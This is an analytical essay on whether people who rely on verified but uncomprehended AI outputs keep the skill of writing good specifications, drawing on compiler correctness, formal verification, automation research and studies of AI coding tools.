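# Abstraction layers as a reply to worries about deskilled specification writers

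## What is the worry about specification writers, and how do abstraction layers answer it?

An abstraction layer is an interface that lets people use a tool by relying on its stated behaviour, without knowing how it works inside. A compiler, for example, turns programmers' source code into machine code that they almost never look at. Engineers use solvers (programs that search for values meeting a set of constraints) and numerical libraries in much the same way. Some researchers think people could use advanced AI systems like this too. The AI would produce a design, program or proof, a mechanical procedure would confirm that it meets the specification someone wrote, and nobody would have to understand it. Critics worry that people who never understand solutions may lose the ability to specify what a solution should do. A common reply is that users of compilers, solvers and libraries have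 long been in this position and have managed well.

The worry is clearest with a domain-restricted AI, one that works only in a technical field, for example because its developers keep it from modelling people or itself. One origin of this setting is the "STEM AI" entry (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Suppose such a system returns a bridge joint in a shape no engineer has ever drawn, or forty thousand lines of code with no structure a reader can recognise. The joint or the code passes every check, but nobody can say why it works.

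### A specification for sorting

A *specification* states the requirements an output must meet, precisely enough for someone to check them. The *specification writer* is the person who decides and states those requirements. The *producer* is the tool or AI system that makes the output, and the *checker* is a procedure that compares the output with the specification and accepts or rejects it.

Take a function that puts a list of numbers in order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, gives the specification in two clauses. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list L,

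Permutation(L, f(L)) ∧ sorted(f(L)).

The "sorted" clause requires that no item in the output be larger than the one after it. The "permutation" clause requires that the output contain exactly the input's items, repeats included, in some order. Neither clause specifies a method, so any sorting algorithm can satisfy them. Both clauses are needed, since without the second, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

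Even here the writer must choose whether to define "sorted" by comparing neighbours or by comparing every pair of positions. With the second definition, the writer must also decide what to say about positions beyond the end of the list. Software Foundations calls all of its definitions reasonable and asks students to prove them equivalent.

A producer could hand over f together with a proof that both clauses hold for every list. Such a proof is a *certificate*, which is evidence delivered with an answer that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. Soundness concerns only whether the output meets the specification. If the list holds patients in an emergency department and f orders them by urgency, the two clauses allow f to shuffle equally urgent patients, but the hospital wants those patients seen in order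 of arrival. This difference between what the specification permits and what its writer wants is a *specification gap*, and a sound checker will still accept the shuffled list.

An abstraction layer also has a *contract*, which states what the layer guarantees and what conditions its inputs must meet. Keles, in an essay on whether language models resemble compilers, uses the example of malloc, the routine C programs use to request memory. It returns the address of a block at least as large as the program requested, or a null value if it fails. The programmer gives up control over where the block lies in exchange for a definite guarantee. For the sorting function, the two clauses are the guarantee, and the condition is that the input must be a list of numbers.

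### The worry as an argument

Put in steps, the worry about specification writers runs like this:

1. Specifying well takes knowledge of what solutions look like and of how they fail.
2. People gain and keep that knowledge mainly by working with solutions: building them, reading them, repairing them.
3. Solutions that nobody comprehends cut people off from this kind of work.
4. So people who depend on such solutions will come to write worse specifications.
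5. A checker compares an output with the specification and with nothing else, so it will accept outputs that carry the specification's mistakes.
6. Therefore the arrangement becomes less safe over time, while the checker's verdicts look just as good as before.

The fourth step describes *deskilling*, in which people lose a skill, or never learn it, because a tool does the work that used to exercise it.

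*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, argues that junior developers cannot learn to write specifications instead of learning to write code, because a developer who cannot read, write and debug code cannot say in enough technical detail what "correct" means. This argument is based on what writing specifications requires. Experiments are needed to test whether coding skill actually declines when a tool does the work.

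The sorting example suggests how working with solutions might help build the skill. The textbook's function inserts items one at a time into a list already in order, and each insertion involves a comparison. If the comparison is "less than or equal to", equal items keep their original order. If it is "less than", they come out reversed. A programmer writing this code for the emergency department must choose between them, so they might notice that ties matter. Someone who only writes the specification "in order, with the same items" can finish without thinking of ties. Keles argues more generally that building by hand forces people to confront design decisions, whereas a generator makes those decisions for them and shows only the surface of the result.

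On the worry about being cut off from solutions, *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes programmers moving from author of the code to supervisor of an AI system, and in many cases on to passive consumer. Those programmers could still read the code if they chose to, but they would not have that choice with a solution they truly could not comprehend. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) supports the claim that mistakes in specifications carry through. When specifications mainly helped people on a project communicate, a bad one caused misunderstandings. Once they are direct input to an AI system, their deficiencies can recur across everything the system generates and in later versions.

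### Wentworth's client

John Wentworth made an earlier argument in AI safety with nearly the same structure in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He was criticising plans to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that people who outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves are in much the same position by default, and that the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck.

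A client who doesn't know the subject may hire a charlatan or misread an honest expert. In Wentworth's examples, she also doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong, so she can't improve by trial and error. He grants that better user interfaces would help, but designing them still takes an expert who knows which mistakes to prevent. He advises clients to learn the subject, and he thinks even modest learning is worthwhile because partial knowledge brings part of the benefit.

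Several commenters thought this proved far too much. Jonathan Paulson replied that people successfully outsource intellectual work all the time, because it is very often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. His example was the iPhone, which no single person could design. Vanessa Kosoy called this principle, that validation is easier than generation, the main source of hope for those who want to outsource research to AI, and said Wentworth had not fully engaged with it. She argued that if the principle were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who needed convincing. Holden Karnofsky added that, contrary to the sketch, non-experts work productively with experts all the time.

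Wentworth answered that outsourcing tends to succeed where the buyers could have done the work themselves, or where the product is standardised enough for other experts to notice bad work. As a counterexample to the more optimistic view, he described his uncle, who is in the septic business and commissioned an app to keep track of customers, which turned out to be a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that people can see that an app is slow and buggy without being able to program. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not tell a competent developer from a poor one in advance, and could not afford to keep buying whole apps until he found one.

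The commenter DirectedEvolution tried to explain when ignorance does no harm. President Kennedy could have offered a bounty for a moon landing without knowing any rocketry, because anybody can see whether astronauts have landed and come back. Louis XV could not have used a bounty to get a smallpox vaccine, because his century had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

Fischer also joked that Wentworth's claim would prove P = NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but the difference would hardly matter if nobody could make good use of a solution they could not have found themselves. Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts from a formally specified problem, so it doesn't address whether the specification matches what people want.

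The principle that checking is easier than making therefore helps a client who already has a good specification. *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws a similar boundary, expressing the most optimism about research that people can evaluate through empirical feedback and formal methods. Karnofsky's position also leaves room for the worry, because he thinks people should do alignment research now partly so that they will be better placed to automate it later.

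### The reply from abstraction layers

The abstraction-layer reply goes further than the principle about checking, because it makes a claim about skill. In its strongest form:

1. Engineers already rely safely on tools whose insides they do not know.
2. Their safety comes from a contract and from good reason to believe that the tool meets it. Knowledge of the insides plays no part.
3. A sound checker gives equally good reason to believe that an AI system's output meets its specification.
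4. The skills that people lose below an abstraction layer are skills they no longer need. Stating what they want is a skill above the layer, and they practise it whenever they use the tool.
5. Therefore people can rely on AI outputs they do not comprehend and still specify well.

In *LLMs are compilers* (2023), Vivek Haldar observed that assembly programming (writing a processor's instructions almost one by one) used to be a skill, and that good compilers made it irrelevant. He expected English prompts to do the same to today's programming languages. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!* (2025), he set aside the complaint that language models are unpredictable. He said the analogy was about a step up in abstraction, and that reliability comes from detailed specifications, tests and feedback. He is more guarded in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* (2026), where he still calls abstraction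 a licence to forget but concedes that in most cases programmers cannot yet throw away AI-written code and confidently regenerate it from the specification.

The case for a sound checker comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributes the rarity of such proofs to the labor they require. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. He expects that AI will make it possible to produce proofs with little labor, and that programmers could then ignore AI-generated code as they ignore a compiler's machine code. Zhang (2025), in *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler*, counts a language model as a compiler once it supplies proofs with its programs.

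The physicist Max Tegmark wants people to trust the proof checker instead of the AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes a scheme he calls vericoding, in which a human writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Finding a proof may be very hard, but 300 lines of Python are enough to check one. He reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Those figures measure how often the AI met a specification, not whether the specification was right. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, and would keep humans responsible for the specification, with AI assistance. Kleppmann also grants that writing specifications will still take expertise. The advocates of proof therefore still need people to do the job that the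 critics worry about.

Nir Shavit, a professor at MIT, goes furthest in giving up human understanding of code. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he predicts that programs will become "algorithmic objects", whose behaviour people can test but whose workings they mostly cannot understand. He wants students to learn to use code that nobody ever needs to read. But he relies on trusted AI tools for correctness, which gives weaker assurance than a small checker that examines a proof. A reader's comment under the essay, not Shavit himself, makes the comparison with earlier steps in abstraction.

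### Three things a person may fail to understand

"Nobody understands it" can mean that people don't understand the tool's inner workings, its particular output, or the problem domain. In the emergency department example, the inner workings are those of the compiler or AI system. The output is the sorting function, and understanding it means knowing which steps it takes and why they put patients in order. The domain is the department itself, where ties are common and the order of arrival matters.

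Usually, the only thing compiler users don't understand is how the compiler works. They have not read the machine code, but they wrote the program it carries out. As Zhang notes, most programming languages make people describe how to compute a result, so programmers know the algorithm even when they know nothing about the translation. They also had to think about the domain to write the program. (Database query languages are a partial exception, since the user states what to find and the software picks the steps.) *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes it as standard practice in some fields for engineers to generate certified code for embedded devices from models in Simulink, a design tool. Much the same holds there, since the engineers work on the model even though they don't edit the code.

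The worry is that people who only write specifications may lose their understanding of both the programs they receive and the domain. Someone who receives a program they don't understand, along with a proof, has no source text that explains its method. Assembly programming could fade without harm because programmers kept devising algorithms at a higher level of abstraction, so we can learn little from its decline about people who stop devising algorithms.

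Haldar cites the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that what matters about a program is its programmers' "theory" of it, meaning their understanding of why it has its shape and how it can change. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, uses "cognitive debt" for the gap between a system's structure and its team's understanding of it, which is mostly a failure to understand the output. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that Storey uses a separate term, "intent debt", for goals and constraints that a project records badly. A team could have either problem without the other.

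In *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), participants expect engineers to manage without becoming experts in formal methods, provided they can judge whether a specification captures what users intend. That judgement draws on knowledge of the domain, which people do not always learn from its solutions. A triage nurse, for example, knows that ties between patients matter without having read a sorting function. The worry is strongest in fields where knowing the domain largely means knowing its solutions. In cryptography, much of what a specification writer needs to know is how earlier protocols worked and how attackers broke them.

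## Does skill at specifying survive when a tool does the work?

One good historical case supports the claim that skill moves up a level. Most programmers stopped writing assembly without forgetting how to program. Compilers took over a narrow kind of work, such as choosing processor instructions and deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Programmers still wrote programs in Fortran or C, ran them, got wrong answers and looked for the mistake. The compiler's error messages pointed to lines of their own source code, and debuggers let them pause a program and step through those lines. Even a programmer who had never seen a processor's instruction set found out several times a day that something she had written was wrong, and roughly where.

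This shows only that a skill can survive when people keep practising it and keep finding out where they went wrong, which is a narrower claim than the reply needs. People who write specifications for outputs they can't comprehend will certainly get the practice. It is less clear whether they will find out where they went wrong, since a sound checker can accept anything the specification permits, even if the writer didn't intend it.

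Some developers describe their skills moving up a layer. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. Some (12.4%) described new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also reported writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, as context and standards for the AI to follow, which is close to writing specifications.

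But these are self-reports from people already in the profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the use of existing skills from the formation of skills in the next generation, and argues that today's data on AI adoption track use far better than formation. The paper adds that people who draw on the history of disruptive technologies rarely state their assumption that the process of forming skills stays intact. It did stay intact with compilers, because newcomers still learned to program by programming. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

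### Bainbridge, Naur and Spolsky

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave human operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is often the hardest part of the old job, and operators almost never practise it. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the effects. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have the same skills.

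A defender of the reply can answer that Bainbridge's operators stopped practising the task they would later have to do, whereas specification writers keep specifying. That is a fair objection, and it limits Bainbridge's argument to knowledge that people gain from other work and then use in a specification. The programmer in the emergency department might have noticed that patients can tie while she was writing code to compare them. If she now writes specifications every week but never writes a comparison, she may keep failing to specify what happens in a tie.

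Written notes from earlier programmers about ties may not solve this. In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), Naur described a group of programmers who set out to extend a compiler that others had written. They had the full program text, the documentation and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of their proposals ignored facilities already in the design and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The original programmers saw the problem at once and could suggest simple changes that fitted. Naur concluded that the original programmers' "theory" of the program, including how it related to the world outside, went beyond anything they could write down.

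Naur's programmers had to change an existing program. If an AI system can generate a fresh program from an amended specification, nobody needs to patch the old one, and part of his worry goes away. But whoever amends the specification still needs a theory of it. Someone who inherits forty clauses and doesn't know why one of them is there may delete it, or keep it long after the reason for it has gone.

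The software developer Joel Spolsky argued in "The Law of Leaky Abstractions" (2002) that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree, meaning that details it should hide still affect the people who use it. One of his examples is SQL, a database query language meant to spare users from knowing how the database carries out their queries. Two logically equivalent queries can differ enormously in speed, so users end up learning those details anyway. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

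Many such leaks are specification gaps. The two clauses for sorting do not mention running time, so a function that satisfies both could take an hour to sort a long list. A writer who knows how sorting algorithms work would think to set a time limit, but other writers will discover the problem only when the screen freezes. People can learn from leaks, however, and after one frozen screen most will remember to mention speed. Leaks that show up too late or too rarely for the writer to learn from them are more troubling.

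### Experiments with AI coding tools

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, with instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, code reading and debugging. The AI group scored on average 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010), or about three quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

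Shen and Tamkin think that the control group learned more because it encountered more errors. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misusing the Trio library, for example by passing it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. That breaks the library's contract, and a programmer who fixes the error learns something about what the contract requires. The groups differed most on the debugging questions, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

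Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. Typing the AI's code by hand gave no notable advantage over pasting it, which suggests that contact with code alone teaches little.

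The experiment provides little evidence about beginners, since only four participants had three years' coding experience or less. It also took about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes that the quiz covered concepts participants had used minutes earlier. The result therefore concerns whether people acquire a skill, not how fast they lose one they have. Participants also wrote no specifications, because the tasks came with full descriptions.

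*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation critics worry about, because some participants received working programs that they had mostly not written. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only syntax help and short generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users finished the game faster and more accurately. Both groups then answered questions about their own programs, seeing only the snippets included in each question.

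| Question about the student's own program | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

These results give the reply some support. The widest gap was in recognising one's own code, which a specification writer doesn't need to do. There was practically no gap in predicting how the website would behave after a change, and behaviour is what a specification describes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users can understand a site's behaviour without understanding its code. Each student answered at most three of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

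The students then had to use only the chatbot to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their programs. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that agent users started from better programs but understood them less, and that these two effects cancelled out.

The agent also hid differences between students. Those with a weak background in web development submitted first programs about as accurate as everyone else's but understood them less. A teacher who checked only whether the programs worked would have missed this gap. However, the study is indirect evidence about specifying, because the students received a list of what the game had to do, and about four in five of their prompts to the agent copied from it.

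In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students in Zurich build small web applications by prompting an AI agent. The code was hidden, so the whole task was to describe the program. Students explored a working sample application, asked the agent to reproduce or extend it, tried out the result and refined their prompts. One application was a meal planner, and another had deliberately opaque labels so that the AI could not infer its purpose. The students also took tests of programming knowledge and general reasoning, and wrote an essay.

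Success correlated with programming test scores at r = .39 and with essay scores at r = .29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for programming knowledge fell to .28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to .19 and was no longer significant. Together, programming knowledge and writing accounted for about 21% of the variation in success.

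Students who knew more about programming tended to get better results, even though none of them could read the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break problems down, or give them useful vocabulary. If so, knowledge from below the layer helps people work above it, contrary to the reply. But a correlation can't establish this, and students who enjoy programming may also just persist longer. Every participant had taken an introductory computer science course, so the study doesn't compare programmers with people who never learned to program. The sample application also showed students the behaviour they had to describe, whereas the hospital's programmer has to realise that ties need a rule.

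### Can people learn to specify without building?

The best evidence for the reply comes from *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which measured requirement writing directly. Thirty novices saw examples of an application's behaviour and wrote a prompt to recreate it. Graders compared the requirements in each prompt with a list written by experts, and also scored the resulting application. A randomly chosen group then practised stating requirements for a Tetris game and an email proofreader, with detailed feedback and without writing any code. Their scores rose by 20%, against 1% for a group that received standard lessons in prompt writing.

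As feedback, a chatbot hinted at missing requirements, and the system revealed the experts' wording once a learner had found a requirement. When a requirement was vague, the system could generate a flawed program that followed its wording in an unwanted way. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier research suggesting that novice programmers may not improve at prompting over 75 minutes when their feedback consists of test cases and generated code. Those learners can see that something failed, but they still have to work out what they left out.

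The main difficulty does seem to be that people leave out information. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined prompts that 80 beginning students wrote in early 2023, and found that the prompts failed because information was missing, not because of their wording. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) likewise concludes that effective prompting takes skills complete novices lack. It discusses a more encouraging study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which code generators appeared to help pre-college learners. But those learners had feedback from instructors and problem descriptions written by experts, so someone else had done much of the specifying.

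Ma and colleagues' training also depended on experts who already knew the right requirements. Specification writers at work don't have a list of the right requirements. If the experts learned what to include by building applications themselves, the training relies on their experience, much as the automated plants Bainbridge described relied on the experience of former manual operators.

None of these experiments followed specification writers over time. Shen and Tamkin, Balepur and colleagues, and Thorgeirsson and colleagues each studied their participants in a single session of about two hours or less. Shen and Tamkin call for research on skill over months and years, and Balepur and colleagues leave long-term effects to future work. A direct test would follow two groups of specification writers for a year, with only one group examining the solutions, and count the gaps in each group's specifications.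 Without such a test, the claims that specification writers will get worse and that they won't are both plausible extrapolations.

### Practice and feedback

Skill at specifying will probably survive where people specify regularly and get feedback richer than pass or fail. Suppose the hospital's programmer specifies a new sorting function every week. She can learn from the checker's verdicts only whether the producer met the clauses she wrote, so if she leaves out a clause about ties, she won't find out from them.

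She could learn about ties from a nurse who complains that a late arrival went ahead of someone equally urgent. She could also learn from a deliberately awkward output that satisfies both clauses but reverses the order of arrival. Tools that help people examine a specification might supply such examples. In each case she compares the output with what the hospital wants.

This feedback also has to arrive soon enough to be useful. A nurse may complain the same day, but if an engineer forgets to specify corrosion resistance for a bridge joint, the mistake may not show for twenty years, by which time the engineer has probably moved on. Engineers in such fields learn about failure largely by studying structures other people built, which becomes much harder if nobody can explain why a structure works.

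People may not seek out the practice. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite an explicit warning. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less. One rarely reviewed its edits and admitted this would be harmful in the long run. An organisation that wants skilled specification writers would probably have to schedule the practice.

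Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period each shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on simulators. She also pointed out that unknown faults can't be simulated. Specification exercises have the same limit, because trainers can only build in omissions they already know about. To learn about other omissions, specification writers would need to keep seeing real solutions and how they fail.

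## Why can programmers rely on compilers they have never read?

Compilers are the reply's best example because nearly all software depends on them and their contract is unusually exact. Leroy states this contract for CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that it translates programs correctly, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

### What a compiler guarantees

The contract compares two programs: the source program S, which the programmer wrote, and the compiled program T. A *behaviour* B is everything an outside observer could see in one run of a program. It includes what the program reads and prints, and whether it finishes, runs forever or *goes wrong*, which means doing something the language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B, and S is *safe* if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. A compiler has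 the property of *semantic preservation* if

S safe ⇒ (for every B, T ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B).

In other words, if the source never goes wrong, then anything the compiled program does is something the source program could have done.

Suppose the hospital's program contains the expression nurse() + doctor(). The function nurse prints N and returns 1, the function doctor prints D and returns 2, and the program then prints the sum. C allows either function to run first, so the source permits two outputs, N D 3 and D N 3. The compiled program may always print the first or always print the second. If it printed N D 4, the compiler would have broken its contract, because the source doesn't permit that output.

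Now suppose the program also divides the total waiting time by the number of patients. It goes wrong on any night when the department is empty. The source is no longer safe, so the contract guarantees nothing about what the compiled program will do. (Compilers make use of this freedom when they optimise code.)

Leroy concludes that the compiled program T satisfies every specification of observable behaviour that the source program S satisfies. For specification writers, this means that someone who proves that the source of the sorting function meets the "sorted" and "permutation" clauses has also proved it for the machine code.

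The compiler also preserves behaviour that nobody thought to specify. If the source code of the sorting function keeps equally urgent patients in order of arrival, the correctly compiled program must do the same, even though neither clause of the specification covers ties. A producer that works from the two clauses alone could order those patients differently and still satisfy both.

Programmers can rely on a compiler because its input is already a complete specification. Apart from a few choices left to the compiler, such as whether to call nurse() or doctor() first, the source determines what the program will do on every input within the language's rules. The programmer can also run the program, and she usually understands the source because she wrote it. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, programmers could stop reading assembly because they understand the source well enough to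 work out why a C program misbehaves. In the essay's account, this took time because early compilers had so many bugs, particularly when optimising, that programmers still had to read assembly as a last resort to explain a failure.

Some things that users care about don't count as behaviour. CompCert's *Context and motivations* leaves out running time and memory use, so a correct compiler could turn a fast program into a slow one. Most programmers can accept this, but cryptographers often can't. Code that handles a password should take the same time whatever the password is, because an attacker who can measure small differences may be able to work out the password. Most programming languages have no way to state that requirement. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, developers had to write assembly by hand until very recently,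 when the company extended LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, to keep the timing constant. So even with a contract this exact, some specialists had to know what was happening below the layer to notice what the contract lacked.

### How often compilers break their contract

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested whether real compilers work correctly. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does some arbitrary calculations, then prints a checksum, a single number that summarises its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

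The difficulty was writing random programs that have only one right answer. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a function's arguments run. If a program depended on any of these, its checksum could differ between two compilers even if neither had a bug. Csmith therefore analyses each fragment as it generates it and discards any that could make the program depend on such behaviour.

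Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Of these, 29 in GCC and 66 in LLVM led to wrong code. GCC's developers put 25 of the 79 bugs in the most urgent category, which blocks a release.

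One of the LLVM bugs shows how such errors arise. A compiler can simplify "x is 2, or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5" after checking that 2 is less than 5. Given "x is 0, or x is less than −3", LLVM made the same check but treated −3 as an unsigned number, which turned it into a huge positive one. The check therefore passed, and LLVM dropped the test for 0. Faulty safety checks like this one were the most common cause of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off, which is the traditional precaution.

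Compilers rarely fail, though. In a test on a million random programs, the newest version of GCC produced wrong code for about 0.005% of them, and the newest version of LLVM for about 0.0002%. The rate was 7.5% for an LLVM version only four releases older. LLVM's developers had since fixed many of the bugs found with Csmith, so LLVM's low rate partly reflects fixes prompted by the same test.

These results are fifteen years old, and both compilers have changed a great deal, but programmers still have to work around compiler bugs. Kelley (2026), who created the programming language Zig, says in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Zig used to optimise across separately compiled parts of a program by default. His team switched off this link-time optimisation after running into too many LLVM bugs.

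Compiler bugs are tolerable in everyday software. CompCert's developers consider them negligible next to the bugs already in the source code. Leroy points out that ordinary testing also gives some protection, because testers run the compiled program and may catch the compiler's mistakes along with the programmer's. Programmers who have never read a compiler therefore have good reason to trust it, since it has a long record and they keep testing its output.

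CompCert did much better than the others. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version then under development and never found it producing wrong code. They found bugs in earlier versions, but these lay outside the proof or in its assumptions. Six were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Two others made CompCert produce an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was valid, but the formal specification of the processor omitted this limit. The assembler, which turns assembly into binary code, rejected the instruction.

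### Proving the compiler or checking each translation

CompCert works in a series of passes, each making a limited change, such as deciding which variables to keep in the processor's registers. Its developers wrote 13 proofs, one for each pass. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole series.

Within a pass, the proof follows the structure of the source program. To show that the compiler handles a + b correctly, the developers assume that it handles a and b correctly, and prove that the code it generates correctly adds the two results. Every large expression consists of smaller ones, so this reasoning covers expressions of any size. On paper the whole proof would fill hundreds of pages that no mathematician would want to check, so a program called Coq checks it. By the developers' estimate, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms.

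A team can also leave the compiler unproved and check each translation separately. This is *translation validation*. A program called a validator receives S and T and returns "true" if it can establish that T preserves the behaviour of S. Someone has to prove, once, that the validator is sound:

Validate(S, T) = true ⇒ T preserves the behaviour of S.

Leroy shows that if an unproved compiler discards every output its validator rejects, users get as strong a guarantee as they would from a proved compiler. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output. But no algorithm can recognise every correct translation, so a sound validator will sometimes reject good code. CompCert's developers used this method for a few optimisations, including one that reorders instructions, because a validator can be much simpler than the optimisation whose output it checks.

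This is good support for the third step of the abstraction-layer reply, which assumes a sound checker but nothing about the producer. An AI system could replace the unproved compiler without anyone having to know how the AI system works.

But a validator compares T with S, so somebody must have written S. The schemes in which an AI system writes both a program and its proof look more like *proof-carrying code*, which Leroy also describes. The producer delivers compiled code with a proof that it satisfies some specification, for example that it never touches memory it isn't allowed to use. The user's checker examines the proof without comparing the code with a source program. The producer decides whatever the specification leaves out, such as the order of tied patients.

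### How engineers check compiled code and circuits

The reply starts from the premise that engineers already rely safely on tools whose inner workings they don't know. This is true, but in fields where failures can kill people, engineers don't simply trust the compiler. Leroy reports that developers of safety-critical software have turned off all optimisations and reviewed the generated assembly by hand, which takes time and makes the programs slower.

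DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how bad a failure could be. Developers must test the compiled program against its requirements, which can reveal compiler errors. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, they must also look for machine code that they can't trace back to the source. They usually measure how much of the source code their tests exercise, which misses any branches the compiler added, so they must verify such additions separately.

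DO-178C also requires *tool qualification*, which is evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose, when the tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Compilers usually don't need qualification because developers test the compiled code. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to tools that could put an error into Level A software, and it requires much the same evidence about the tool's development as about the development of the aircraft software. It is hard to see how a present-day language model could meet that standard, since nobody can trace its billions of learned numbers to a set of requirements. Under these rules, developers of AI-written flight software would have to rely on checking the software itself.

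Chip designers routinely check each translation. They write code that describes a circuit's behaviour, and a synthesis tool turns it into a network of logic gates. An *equivalence checker* then compares the two. Registers hold values between ticks of the chip's clock, and the checker pairs the registers in the code with those in the network. For each pair, it searches for an input that would make the logic feeding the two registers give different results.

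For instance, the description might contain "a and (b or c)" where the network computes "(a and b) or (a and c)". Three inputs have only eight combinations, and the two formulas agree on all of them. Real circuits have too many combinations to list, so the checker uses a solver to prove that the two versions agree on all of them. Designers often repeat the comparison when later steps change the network. This is translation validation for hardware, and it has the same limit, since any mistake in the original description will carry over to the network.

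These practices fit the second step of the reply fairly well, since the engineers need to know little about how the compiler or synthesis tool works. However, they trust a particular output largely because they have examined it, and some of the work needs people who can read machine code.

### Does it matter that AI systems are not deterministic?

Many programmers reject the comparison with compilers because an AI system may give a different answer each time. Trail of Bits argues that the move from assembly to C and then to Python kept both determinism and the programmer's meaning, and that language models guarantee neither. In *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, Seemann (2026) says the translation from each level to the one below should be well defined and deterministic. He concludes that prompting a language model in ordinary words meets neither condition, though he accepts that people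 who define "abstraction" more loosely may apply it to AI.

Seemann's two conditions are separate, and determinism is the less important one. If a C compiler ordered the calls to nurse() and doctor() at random, two compilations of the same source could produce programs that print different things, and both would satisfy semantic preservation. A sound validator's verdict is also just as reliable when the compiler it checks behaves randomly.

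A deterministic tool can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the GCC shipped with one version of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255. This happened at every optimisation level, so recompiling the function would have produced the same wrong answer.

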